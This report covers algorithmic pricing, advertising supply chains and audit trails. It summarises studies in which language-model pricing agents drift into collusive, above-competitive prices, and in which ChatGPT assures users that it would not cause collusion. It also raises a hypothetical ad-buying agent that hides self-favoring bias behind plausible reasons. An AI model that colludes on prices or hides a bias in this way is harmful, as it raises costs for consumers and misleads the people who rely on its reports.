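Zhao and Berman (2025) studied pricing and advertising together on Amazon in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, and found that the effect of pricing algorithms also depends on how much shoppers compare products. When shoppers compare more, prices rise above the competitive level, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Shoppers compare electronics much more than toothpaste, for example, so experiments that leave out advertising may be a poor guide to toothpaste prices.

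### Language models that set prices

The objection about slow learning largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained on a great deal of writing about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each seller's model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next round. Prices were well above the competitive level by the end of 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one price change an hour.

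The researchers compared two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. Both told the model to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different pricing strategies. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither suggested cooperating or avoiding a price war.

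With the wording about undercutting, the average price on the kettle scale was $16.89 and the profit gain was 55%. With the wording about profitability, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. A difference in knowledge does not explain the gap, because the models answered yes 20 times out of 20 under each set of instructions when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more.

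The plans written under the profitability wording contained more concern about price wars. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 39 cents on the kettle scale, and fell by 38 cents when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Replacing the plan also erased the model's other notes, so the experiment did not perfectly isolate the effect of the sentence, but the content probably mattered because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

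Actual retaliation was mild. In the round after a rival cut its price by a dollar, a model's price fell by an average of about 10 cents with the profitability wording and 2 cents with the other. On the kettle scale, those responses are too small to make undercutting unprofitable, so the text about price wars may have done more to keep prices up than a price war would have. Fish and colleagues also ran a seller with one wording against a seller with the other. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller told about undercutting earned more.

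The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability wording. The average price was $17.90 and the average profit $272, a profit gain of 43%. Two sellers steadily charging $17.90 would each have earned about $325, so the lower average profit shows that results varied a lot between runs.

Coordination is weaker when sellers differ in certain ways. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature at a time.

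| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow, so a difference in ability did not restore competition. Differences in patience and data did much more to restore it, perhaps because a less patient or less informed seller is a less reliable partner. A test with GPT-5-mini confirmed the main patterns. But real firms may not differ in patience or data. If many merchants rent the same tool with the same default instructions, their programs will resemble the pair at the top of the table.

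Sellers may also not know what their software is doing. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it would not. A merchant could ask the same question in good faith, be reassured, and still end up charging a coordinated price.

### Looking for an agreement

Competition law mostly looks for an agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and merely charging the same high price as a competitor is not enough to violate it. Courts have been lenient toward tacit coordination partly because people seemed unlikely to manage it without talking. Courts also have no obvious remedy for it, because there are no meetings to forbid and a judge can hardly forbid a shop to look at its rival's prices.

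Pricing programs weaken the assumption that tacit coordination is rare, and they leave no emails for investigators to find. But Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority can demand a program and test it in a simulated market, which it can't do with a sales manager. For language models, the test would have to include the exact instructions, given how much one or two sentences changed prices. Even then, a court could learn little about the seller's intentions from innocent-looking instructions. US Justice Department official Daniel Glad warned companies in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

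A broader definition of agreement would still miss some of the harm. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, emphasize that ordinary repricing software can raise prices without even tacit collusion. The slow kettle seller charging $16.40 has done nothing that a ban on conspiracy would cover. Some proposals would therefore make firms liable for outcomes instead of agreements.

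### RealPage and the new state laws

Existing law applies more easily to shared pricing software, because there are contracts and data to examine. The largest dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, claiming that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents.

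A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* after an October 15 filing. The fund covers people who rented from landlords licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices. Because the case ended in settlements, the court did not decide whether using the software amounted to a conspiracy.

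Government cases have produced a series of smaller settlements. In June 2026 a Blackstone subsidiary agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360 also reported that the property manager Willow Bridge settled with the Justice Department in July and that two more landlords agreed in September to pay the District of Columbia $9.3 million. The Justice Department had proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less data. But sellers in the experiment lost information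 about rivals' past prices, while landlords can still look up many advertised rents.

Two states have written rules for shared pricing software. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only housing. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyzes data from two or more landlords. It does not require proof that the landlords made a deal. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It covers pricing methods that draw on competitors' data and that two or more businesses use. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage. Neither law would apply to two kettle sellers whose separate programs, each using only public prices,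 had both arrived at $17.80.

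## Hidden costs in automated advertising

A shop and its customer both know the price of a sale, but in automated advertising the buyer and seller usually know different prices. The advertiser knows what it spent to show an ad, the news site knows what it earned from the slot, and several companies in between keep the difference. An advertiser could wait a year for a full account of its money and still not get one, mainly because the money passes through many firms with incompatible records, and some of those firms would rather not disclose what they take. Speed and learned models are lesser obstacles.

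### Where the money goes

In 2018 ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, commissioned the accounting firm PwC to trace its members' money through this chain. The averages below come from the resulting study, ISBA (2020), converted from pence per pound to cents per dollar.

| Who receives it | Cents |
|---|---|
| Media agency, which plans the campaign | 7 |
| Buying platform, which values slots and bids | 8 |
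| Firms that deliver the ad, supply data or check where it appeared | 10 |
| Unknown | 15 |
| Selling platform, which offers the slot for the publisher | 8 |
| Other technology on the publisher's side | 1 |
| Publisher | 51 |

Suppose the saucepan maker spends one dollar, enough for a few hundred showings. The agency, the buying platform and the other firms on the advertiser's side take 25 cents, and the buying platform records winning bids for the remaining 75. The selling platform records only 60 cents coming in for the same showings, so 15 cents disappeared between the two platforms, even though each one's books may be in order. Of the 60 cents, the selling platform keeps 8, another cent pays for technology, and the news site gets 51.

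Advertisers and publishers can't see what happens between them, because each company mostly has contracts with its neighbors in the chain. The saucepan maker can ask its agency for figures, but it has no agreement with the selling platform, and the publisher has none with the buying platform. PwC sometimes needed permission from four parties to see one set of data about part of a chain. Fees can surprise even a company's direct partner. Selling platforms took an average of about 14% of publishers' revenue, compared with about 12% in their contracts, though later corrections may have reduced the difference. Some participants seemed not to know that one type of auction carried an extra 5% fee.

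### The British audits

Fifteen advertisers, including Tesco and Unilever, took part, along with 12 large publishers such as The Guardian. Between January 1 and March 20, 2020, the advertisers' ads appeared 267 million times on these publishers' sites. PwC could match only 31 million of those impressions, or 12%, from one end of the chain to the other.

To match an ad impression, PwC had to find it in the records of both platforms. Some companies recorded every impression, while others kept only totals. They also used different currencies, names for revenue and time formats, with one writing the time as a date and another as a 13-digit number. The 15 advertisers reached the 12 publishers through 290 distinct chains of companies. The study took nine months longer than planned.

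The missing 15% made the headlines, but ISBA's *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency* describes the 12% as the starker number. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, also stresses data access and quality in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* That emphasis is justified, because the 15% applies only to the 12% of showings with records good enough to match, and nobody knows how much went missing from the other 88%.

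The finding that publishers get half the money also depends on how the average is taken. The 51% figure counts every chain equally, however few ads passed through it. The 12 publishers individually received between 49% and 67%, with a simple average of about 58%.

PwC could not identify the missing money, which might have included undisclosed fees, price reductions after the auction, currency conversion, resale of slots between technology firms, or errors in the data. The gap ranged from nothing to 86% of spending across chains, and was between 2% and 23% for most. It tended to be larger where the platforms' visible fees were lower. Hidden fees would produce this pattern, but it could also appear without them, because the shares of each dollar must add up to 100 cents and a lower visible fee leaves more for the other shares.

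A second study by ISBA and PwC, published in January 2023, put the unattributable part at only 3%. *Publishers praise programmatic progress, but now urge scrutiny of the long tail* (McCarthy, 2023) reports that publishers were also getting a larger share. Mi3, a trade publication, attributes the better matching to more standardized data, better access to records of individual showings, and clearer contracts. This suggests that poor bookkeeping accounted for much of the original gap. But some companies may also have dropped hidden charges once they knew that auditors would return, and the averages don't distinguish between the two explanations. Critics cited by Mi3 also noted that the industry still could not match 96% of showings from end to end.

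### Ads that nobody sees

A publisher can receive its full share for an ad that loads at the bottom of a page and never appears on the screen. So in 2023 the US Association of National Advertisers (ANA) measured how much spending went to ads that a person had a chance to see. Its study covered 21 marketers, $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion ad impressions.

Of each dollar that entered a buying platform, 29 cents went to fees. Another 35 cents went to ads that were off-screen, were shown to bots, couldn't be measured, or appeared on "made for advertising" sites. The remaining 36 cents paid for ads that reached consumers. The 36% figure isn't comparable with ISBA's 51%, because the ANA left out agency fees and ISBA didn't check whether anyone could see the ads.

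A made-for-advertising site exists only to carry ads. A typical one might spread "40 dream kitchens" over dozens of pages and attract visitors with cheap ads on other sites. Suppose it pays 2 cents for a visitor, who then clicks through ten pages with six ads on each. At $1 per thousand showings, those 60 ads bring in 6 cents. The visitor is a real person and the ads are on the screen, so the site meets the criteria of a buying program set to find cheap, visible slots.

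Advertisers have since largely stopped buying from these sites. The ANA now runs a quarterly benchmark with TAG TrustNet and Fiducia. ANA (2025) reported that the typical participant spent 0.8% of its money on such sites in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 15% two years earlier. A later ANA (2025) release put the share at 0.39% for the third quarter.

The share of spending that passes all the ANA's checks has grown more slowly. It rose from 36% in 2023 to 41% in early 2025, according to HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025). It slipped back later that year, then reached 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026, the ANA's latest count (2026). Fees were 27.2%, only slightly less than in 2023, so most of the improvement came from avoiding poor placements. The comparison is rough because the participants changed and connected television became a much larger part of their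 spending.

Off-screen showings took 10.1% in that quarter and bots took 0.1%. If the categories still add up as they did in 2023, about 17.5 cents of each dollar remain. Most of this presumably paid for showings that nobody could measure, since so little now goes to made-for-advertising sites. People may have seen many of those ads, so not all of the money was necessarily wasted.

In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of participants turned 54.0% of their spending into ads that passed the checks, compared with 32.1% for the other half, according to an earlier ANA (2026) release. Advertisers that manage their suppliers closely can apparently raise this share considerably, although they may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of ads they buy.

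### Beyond the auditors' reach

All these figures come from companies that agreed to an audit. In the 2020 study, each advertiser's ads appeared on an average of 40,524 websites, and only 19% of ad impressions were on participating publishers' sites. PwC expected the thousands of smaller sites to look worse. ISBA's study also covered only "disclosed" buying, so it couldn't measure the private markups some agencies charge when they buy ad slots themselves and resell them to clients.

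The audits also measure only whether people could have seen an ad, not whether they looked at it. An ad counts as viewable if enough of it stays on the screen for long enough. Digiday's *‘Unknown delta’* adds that the 2020 study did not account for fraud or visibility, so the share of money that bought a real audience was probably lower than 51%.

Even perfect payment records would not show whether an auction was fair. The auction's rules are in software that runs on the operator's computers. A bidder learns whether it won and what it must pay, and the publisher learns which ad will appear. If the operator gives one bidder an advantage, the transaction can still look like an ordinary sale to the highest bidder.

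### How Google ran its auctions

Google can do this because it runs several parts of the ad supply chain. It owns tools for advertisers, an exchange called AdX, and an ad server called DoubleClick for Publishers, which decides which ad fills each slot on a site. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for exchanges and publisher ad servers and had unlawfully tied the two products together. She rejected a further claim about advertisers' tools.

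From 2014, publishers tried to reduce their dependence on Google through header bidding, in which code on the page collects bids from several exchanges before offering the ad slot to Google. But Google's ad server handled those bids, so Google's exchange had access to the best one before bidding. Google called this advantage Last Look. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that Google could then win by bidding slightly more.

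Suppose the best outside bid is $3.00 per thousand showings, and a buyer on Google's exchange values the slot at $4.00. Without knowing the outside bid, the buyer might offer $3.50. Last Look shows it the outside bid, so it can win at $3.01, which costs the publisher 49 cents. If another buyer values the slot at $3.20 and would have offered $2.80, Last Look lets it win at $3.01. The publisher then gains a cent, and the rival exchange loses a slot it would otherwise have won. Over time, rivals tend to win the slots that better-informed buyers didn't want, the same problem a market maker faces with better-informed traders. Rivals may respond by bidding less, which hurts publishers again.

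Google's Unified Pricing Rules prohibited a publisher that suspected this from responding with a higher minimum price for Google's exchange, say $3.50. Publishers knew the rule but could not see the reason for it. Internal material that the Justice Department uncovered showed that Google meant the rule to undermine header bidding.

Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* that the government's evidence also suggested Google replaced one unfair policy with another whenever customers objected. This is easy when the rules are software, because a single update can change the terms of every auction at once. A publisher whose income then falls by 3% has no obvious way to tell whether the update or a weak month for advertising caused the drop. Google can also introduce improvements quietly, as it did when it began to remove the Unified Pricing Rules in Europe in November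 2025 (AdExchanger, 2025).

### The remedies

The US government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and give up its ad server, which an independent body would then have run as open-source software. The Justice Department's lawyers argued that an owner could otherwise still "manipulate computer algorithms" (So, 2026, *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*). On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema declined to order a breakup, which she called "neither realistic nor needed" in an opinion the court released two weeks later.

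Google must instead connect its exchange and ad server to Prebid, an open-source system for header bidding. It must drop the Unified Pricing Rules for sales that go through intermediaries, and it must not bring back Last Look or First Look, which let its exchange buy a slot before rivals could bid. Publishers will get data on the exchange's bids and can take their data to a rival ad server. Google's tool for smaller advertisers must not favor Google's exchange. Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

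Open-source software would have let any publisher read the auction rules and test them. A disclosure is useful only if it matches the software in use, and a monitor and a technical committee will have to check that it does. The bid data should help, because a publisher that can compare all the bids for a slot can see whether the best one won. Detecting an unfair advantage in how Google arrived at its own bid will be harder.

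Montoya calls the measures a good first step but points out their limits. They last six years, not the fifteen the government had asked for, and the judge rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation. Google's DV360, the buying platform for large advertisers, is exempt from the orders on data sharing and connections with rivals. Large advertisers will therefore learn less about their end of the chain than publishers will about theirs.

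European regulators may still go further. On September 5, 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favoring its own advertising services. The decision, *Case AT.40670* (2025), covers Google's dominance in publisher ad servers and in tools for buying ads on the open web, where the US claim had failed. According to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission believed that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem. But it let Google propose a solution first, and a year later it had still not decided on a breakup (Euractiv, *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement*, 2026).

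### Machines as the audience

Bots can also take the place of readers, so that one program offers a slot, another buys it, and a third simulates a person viewing the ad. A bot that loads one page a second, with three slots on each page, generates 259,200 impressions a day. At $3 per thousand, advertisers pay about $778, and the page's owner receives about $400 of that at the average share ISBA found.

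The operators of Methbot, a fraud that US prosecutors described in a 2018 indictment, used software to imitate people viewing ads. Between 2014 and 2016 they rented more than 1,900 servers in data centers. Their software scrolled through pages, moved an imaginary mouse and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. The pages posed as parts of more than 5,000 genuine websites, and the group leased over 650,000 internet addresses to make the servers look like home computers. Advertisers paid more than $7 million for ads that no person saw. The programs that bought the ads bid sensibly on false information, so a routine test would have revealed no fault in them.

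The industry responded with software that tries to detect bots before a bid or remove ads shown to them from the bill afterwards. It also introduced public lists of who may sell a site's ad slots. In the 2020 study, advertisers' most common safeguards were checks after the ad had appeared and lists of banned sites. A list of banned sites would not have stopped Methbot, because its pages used the names of respectable publishers.

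The ANA's figure of 0.1% suggests that these defenses now work well for large advertisers that monitor their spending, but it includes only detected bots. In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that big brands' ads had reached bots despite the filters, including some bots that openly identified themselves. DoubleVerify, which sells such filters, disputed the report and sued Adalytics. DoubleVerify said it removes such showings from the count afterwards, so advertisers do not pay for them. An ad can therefore reach a bot without appearing in the final bill, but the advertiser has to trust the filtering company to deduct it.

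AI agents that browse the web for someone make it harder to distinguish genuine visits from fraudulent ones. An agent that compares saucepans for its owner is not committing fraud, and the owner may well buy a saucepan, but no person saw the ads on the pages it visited. Advertisers and publishers will have to decide whether to count such visits.

### Agents that buy the ads

AI agents could take over work that media agencies do now. In October 2025 a group of companies including Yahoo and PubMatic, which runs a selling platform, launched the Ad Context Protocol, a common format for messages between agents. An advertiser's agent could describe a campaign in ordinary language, receive offers from publishers' agents and order a block of ad showings without an auction for each slot.

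IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for the industry, took a different approach in November 2025 with its Agentic RTB Framework. The framework keeps the auction but lets other companies run their agents on the exchange's or platform's computers, so the agents can respond without the delay of sending data elsewhere. In January 2026, IAB Tech Lab published a plan to extend its existing standards to agents.

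Direct deals could make the dollar easier to follow. If the saucepan maker's agent agreed on a price with the news site's agent, both sides would have a record of the same price, and there would be no unexplained gap between 75 cents and 60. This works only if the payment is also direct. If the agent sends its order through the existing platforms, their fees remain and the agent's fee is added to them. A common message format also makes records easier to compare, as ISBA wanted, but advertisers would still need contracts giving them the right to see other companies' records.

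Agents could also make favoritism harder to prove. Last Look was a definite rule that investigators could describe and a judge could ban. Suppose a company sells advertising space and also supplies the agent that chooses where to advertise. The agent's training or instructions might make it slightly favor the company's own space, and it could give a plausible reason for every purchase. An auditor would have to test the agent on many similar offers from different sellers to find the bias.

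### Concealment or emergent failure?

Last Look was closer to ordinary concealment than to an emergent failure. Rivals lost sales because of an advantage built into Google's system, and someone with access to that system could have found it without studying the other programs. A human auctioneer could also tell a friend the best sealed bid, but automation let Google do the equivalent for each ad slot while a page loaded, and the losing bidders saw nothing unusual.

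The missing 15% resulted partly from the interaction of many separate business decisions, which produced 290 chains with incompatible records that nobody had planned. But the programs did not drive one another to a bad outcome, as the booksellers' programs did, and the gap shrank once companies kept and shared better records.

Made-for-advertising sites come closest to an emergent failure. The buying programs selected cheap, visible slots, the site owners supplied them, and nobody had to lie. Yet even here, an advertiser could set its own buying platform to avoid such sites without needing the rest of the market to change.

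## Records and reconstruction

To explain what happened in a machine-run market, people need records of who did what, and in what order. Because such records were missing, auditors of British advertising had to leave out 88% of the ad impressions they set out to trace. The investigation of the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 took almost five months, even though officials could demand data by law.

### Five requirements

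| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Identity | One trader who uses four brokers looks like four traders |
| Synchronized time | An effect can seem to come before its cause |
| Complete coverage | Cancelled orders, or a whole trading venue, drop out of sight |
| Common format | Investigators count an order twice or cannot match it at all |
| Right of access | The records exist, but the people who need them may not see them |

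In 2010 a US exchange's records named the broker behind an order but not the broker's customer. SEC staff had to request trade records from the broker and match them with the exchange's data to identify the customer. They needed a third set of data, from the broker's own systems, to find the exact time of the customer's trade. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2012) that this could take many months and that some investigators gave up trying to work out when trades had happened. No analysis could detect a scheme spread over several brokers if nothing in the data linked the accounts.

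Investigators often infer causes from the order of events, so inaccurate clocks can mislead them. Suppose one firm sells shares and another cancels its bids 50 milliseconds later. If the first firm's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and the second's is 40 milliseconds slow, the records show the cancellation 30 milliseconds before the sale. An investigator might conclude that the missing bids made the sale so damaging, when in fact the sale prompted the cancellation.

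Partial coverage can be worse than none, because it can make a failing market look healthy. On the day of the Flash Crash, orders in the E-mini future within about 0.1% of the current price stayed steady all morning and for most of the afternoon. But the complete order book showed investigators that buy orders had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., as SEC adviser Berman (2010) explained to a conference of traders that October in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*.

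A common format mainly requires companies to use the same order number for the same order. When a broker passes an order to an exchange, both companies record it. Unless the two entries share that number, an investigator may mistake them for two orders and think that twice as many shares were on offer. The British auditors sometimes needed permission from four companies to access one set of data.

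### Why the 2010 inquiry took almost five months

The crash affected two markets with very different records. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, whose audit trail identified both accounts in every trade and linked each trade to a numbered order. Kirilenko and colleagues used this record to sort traders by behavior. The CFTC assembled its data within weeks and finished a detailed analysis by early July.

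Shares traded on many venues, and each exchange had its own formats and conventions. SEC staff first tried to rebuild the order books from existing audit trails, but they could not remove the duplicates or put events from different sources in sequence. They then combined more than 5.3 billion order-book records from the four exchanges that could supply them. A dedicated team worked on this for three months, and the data were not in one database until mid-August. The reconstruction covered an estimated 90% of that day's orders and trades.

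Until then, nobody could tell whether buyers had disappeared first from the futures market or from the share market, and therefore which crisis could have set off the other. They had disappeared first from the futures market. The staff worked mostly minute by minute, because the firms that supplied the data had warned them that a reconstruction to the millisecond was impossible. This was precise enough to establish the order of the two crises, but too coarse to show which firm's withdrawal prompted another's.

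The data also did not show why market makers had left. The record of a firm cancelling its bids at 2:46 looks the same whether the firm had reached a loss limit, suspected faulty data or feared bad news. To find out, SEC teams of 20 or more staff spent the summer interviewing traders for hours at a time, at the peak seeing three or four firms a day. According to Berman, firms described hitting their risk limits and not knowing whether to believe the prices on their screens. The staff had instead expected to hear a lot about exchanges' differing rules for slowing trading and for bypassing one another.

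The mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 contracts was a similar case. Investigators knew about it by May 18, twelve days after the crash. But the program sold half of those contracts after 2:45, when the price was already recovering, and its individual sales did not match all the price moves. The staff gave the sale a leading role in their explanation only after studying, second by second, how other traders reacted to it, and researchers with the same records still disagree about it. When the SEC argued for better records in the Federal Register, it promised an account of "what happened, and possibly why", and it was right not to promise more certainty about the cause.

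### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a single audit trail for US shares and options on May 26, 2010, twenty days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The system was complete in July 2024.

Brokers and exchanges now report every order they receive, pass on, change, cancel or fill. Suppose a fund's broker gets an order for 1,000 shares. It sends 600 to an exchange and 400 to a trading firm, which passes 100 of those to a second exchange. At each handover, both companies report a shared identifier. The consolidated audit trail links the orders by following these identifiers from company to company, a method the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". All the linked orders get one number. A separate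 code for each customer lets regulators follow that customer across brokers.

The recording of cancelled orders is an important gain. The older system, through which the SEC requests records from brokers, holds only completed trades. A list of trades omits almost everything that a spoofer such as Navinder Sarao did wrong, because spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them.

The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The system took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the forecast. Options account for some of the growth. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, according to SEC staff.

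Even so, the trail would not fully cover a repeat of May 6, because it leaves out futures, which a different regulator oversees. Investigators would again have to match two sets of records at the point where the crisis crossed from one market to the other. The trail's timestamps are also imprecise by the standards of the firms it covers. Under the SEC's latest proposal, most business clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, and those used only for manual orders within a second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two brokers' clocks could both comply and still differ by 100 milliseconds, while trading races in London were typically won by 10 microseconds or less. An exchange's own clock can show whose message arrived there first, but investigators could not use two brokers' clocks to tell who acted first in a race that close.

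### Who pays, and whose names are in it

In 2016 the SEC expected the consolidated audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025, then $156 million for 2026. At 2024 volumes, the 2026 budget comes to about a dollar for every million events, so the total is large because there are so many events. Regulators have saved money partly by keeping and processing less data. The cuts the SEC approved in March 2026 include keeping data for less time, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

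Opinions differ on who let the costs grow. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, operates the system through a subsidiary. FINRA (2026) calls an audit trail essential but attributes much of the cost to design choices in the SEC's rule. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the way the system is funded and governed. Both explanations can be true. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that governs the system, and by FINRA's lawyers' count, four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no vote but pay part of the bill, most recently through a fee to cover May to December 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

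The brokers challenged the SEC's order on how to divide the costs, and a federal appeals court threw it out in 2025. The SEC issued a new order in March 2026, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged it within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the system.

Privacy is the other complaint. The original plan called for names, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC waived the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and US customers' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held. Regulators now see a customer's code in the trail and must ask the broker who the customer is. In July, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reported that the trade group, after an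 investigation into leaked SEC case files, had renewed its demand to remove small investors' identifiers altogether.

The names have been removed, so presumably only the codes are left to remove. Losing the codes would hurt regulators much more than losing the names did. An investigator can request a name from a broker separately, but without the codes, one trader with four brokers would again look like four traders.

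On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the trail itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same data, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). FINRA, SIFMA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had all supported funding through Congress. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the existing system continues in the meantime. The change would put the SEC alone in charge of both the costs and the data, but the trail would then depend on Congress's yearly budget.

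### Europe's clocks and algorithm codes

The European Union adopted stricter rules than the US proposal on clock accuracy and on identifying trading programs. Under MiFID II, which took effect in January 2018, high-frequency traders and the fastest venues had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, a limit 500 times tighter than the 50 milliseconds in the US proposal. The tolerance was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. Two firms that met the strictest standard could still have clocks 200 microseconds apart, so their timestamps could not establish who acted first when the gap was only ten microseconds.

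Firms also have to mark orders with codes for the algorithm that decided to trade and the one that carried out the decision. If a share price jumps, a regulator can use these codes to see whether a particular algorithm was active at the time. With only the firm's name, the regulator couldn't separate that algorithm's orders from those of the firm's other algorithms.

A code identifies a program without describing it. If Knight Capital's orders had carried such codes in 2012, an outsider might have traced the faulty trades to one program within minutes, but would not have learned about the outdated server. European regulators can therefore also ask a firm to describe its strategies and the limits it sets on them. Coverage is weaker than in the US system because each venue stores its own order records and hands them over on request, so anyone investigating an event across several exchanges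 has to gather the data first.

### Who sold this ad slot?

Advertising standards deal mainly with identity. The Methbot fraudsters could sell fake slots in the names of real websites because buyers had no easy way to check whether a seller represented a site. In 2017 IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a text file that a publisher puts on its site. Each line gives the name of a company that may sell the site's slots, the account number used at that company, and whether the account belongs to the publisher or a reseller. When a buying platform receives a bid request for a slot on a news site, it looks up the account in the site's file and declines to bid if the account is not listed.

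Two further standards followed in 2019. Under the first, selling platforms and exchanges publish a file named sellers.json, which lists the account numbers they have issued and names each holder unless the holder asks for confidentiality. Under the second, a bid request can include a supply-chain record, with one entry for each company that handles the sale and a mark showing whether the chain is complete. If a news site sells through a reseller on an exchange, the saucepan maker's buying platform should find both the reseller and the exchange in the record, and can check each against the published files.

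Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, tracked ads.txt, the first of these files, for 15 months. More than 60% of the popular sites that sold slots by auction had adopted it, and exchanges and advertisers mostly seemed to respect it. But some major exchanges bought slots from unauthorized sellers, and many files contained errors that someone had to fix before using the files.

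The entries are also only declarations, so they work as identification only if someone checks who is behind each one. In *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022), Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq found misinformation sites that shared seller accounts with unrelated websites. Because the accounts were genuine and the records looked acceptable, reputable brands' ads ran on pages those brands would have avoided.

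These files don't contain prices. To find out how much each company kept, an advertiser needs log-level data, which has one row for each time an ad is shown, with the time, identifiers, bid and fees. Better access to this data probably helped narrow the unexplained gap in ISBA's audits. Anyone can download an ads.txt file, but an advertiser still has to secure access to log-level data in its contract with each company.

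### When everyone can read the prices

Germany has collected nearly ideal price records for one product, motor fuel. Since 2013, petrol stations have had to report each price change for standard petrol and diesel to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office within five minutes. The unit passes the data to apps that show drivers the cheapest station nearby. Every entry lists a station, a time and a price in the same format, and researchers can get the full history.

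The records show which station changed its price but not what software set the new price, so Assad and colleagues had to guess which stations had bought pricing algorithms. A field identifying the pricing program, like the European code for trading algorithms, would have removed the guesswork, but it would not have shown what the program had learned.

Public prices, unlike trading records kept by a regulator, are visible to competitors, which can make tacit coordination easier. If rivals' software detects a station's price cut within minutes, the station gains little from it.

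Denmark's concrete market is the classic warning about the risk of publishing firms' prices. In 1993 the country's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, to stimulate competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and thought the likeliest reason was better coordination among the firms.

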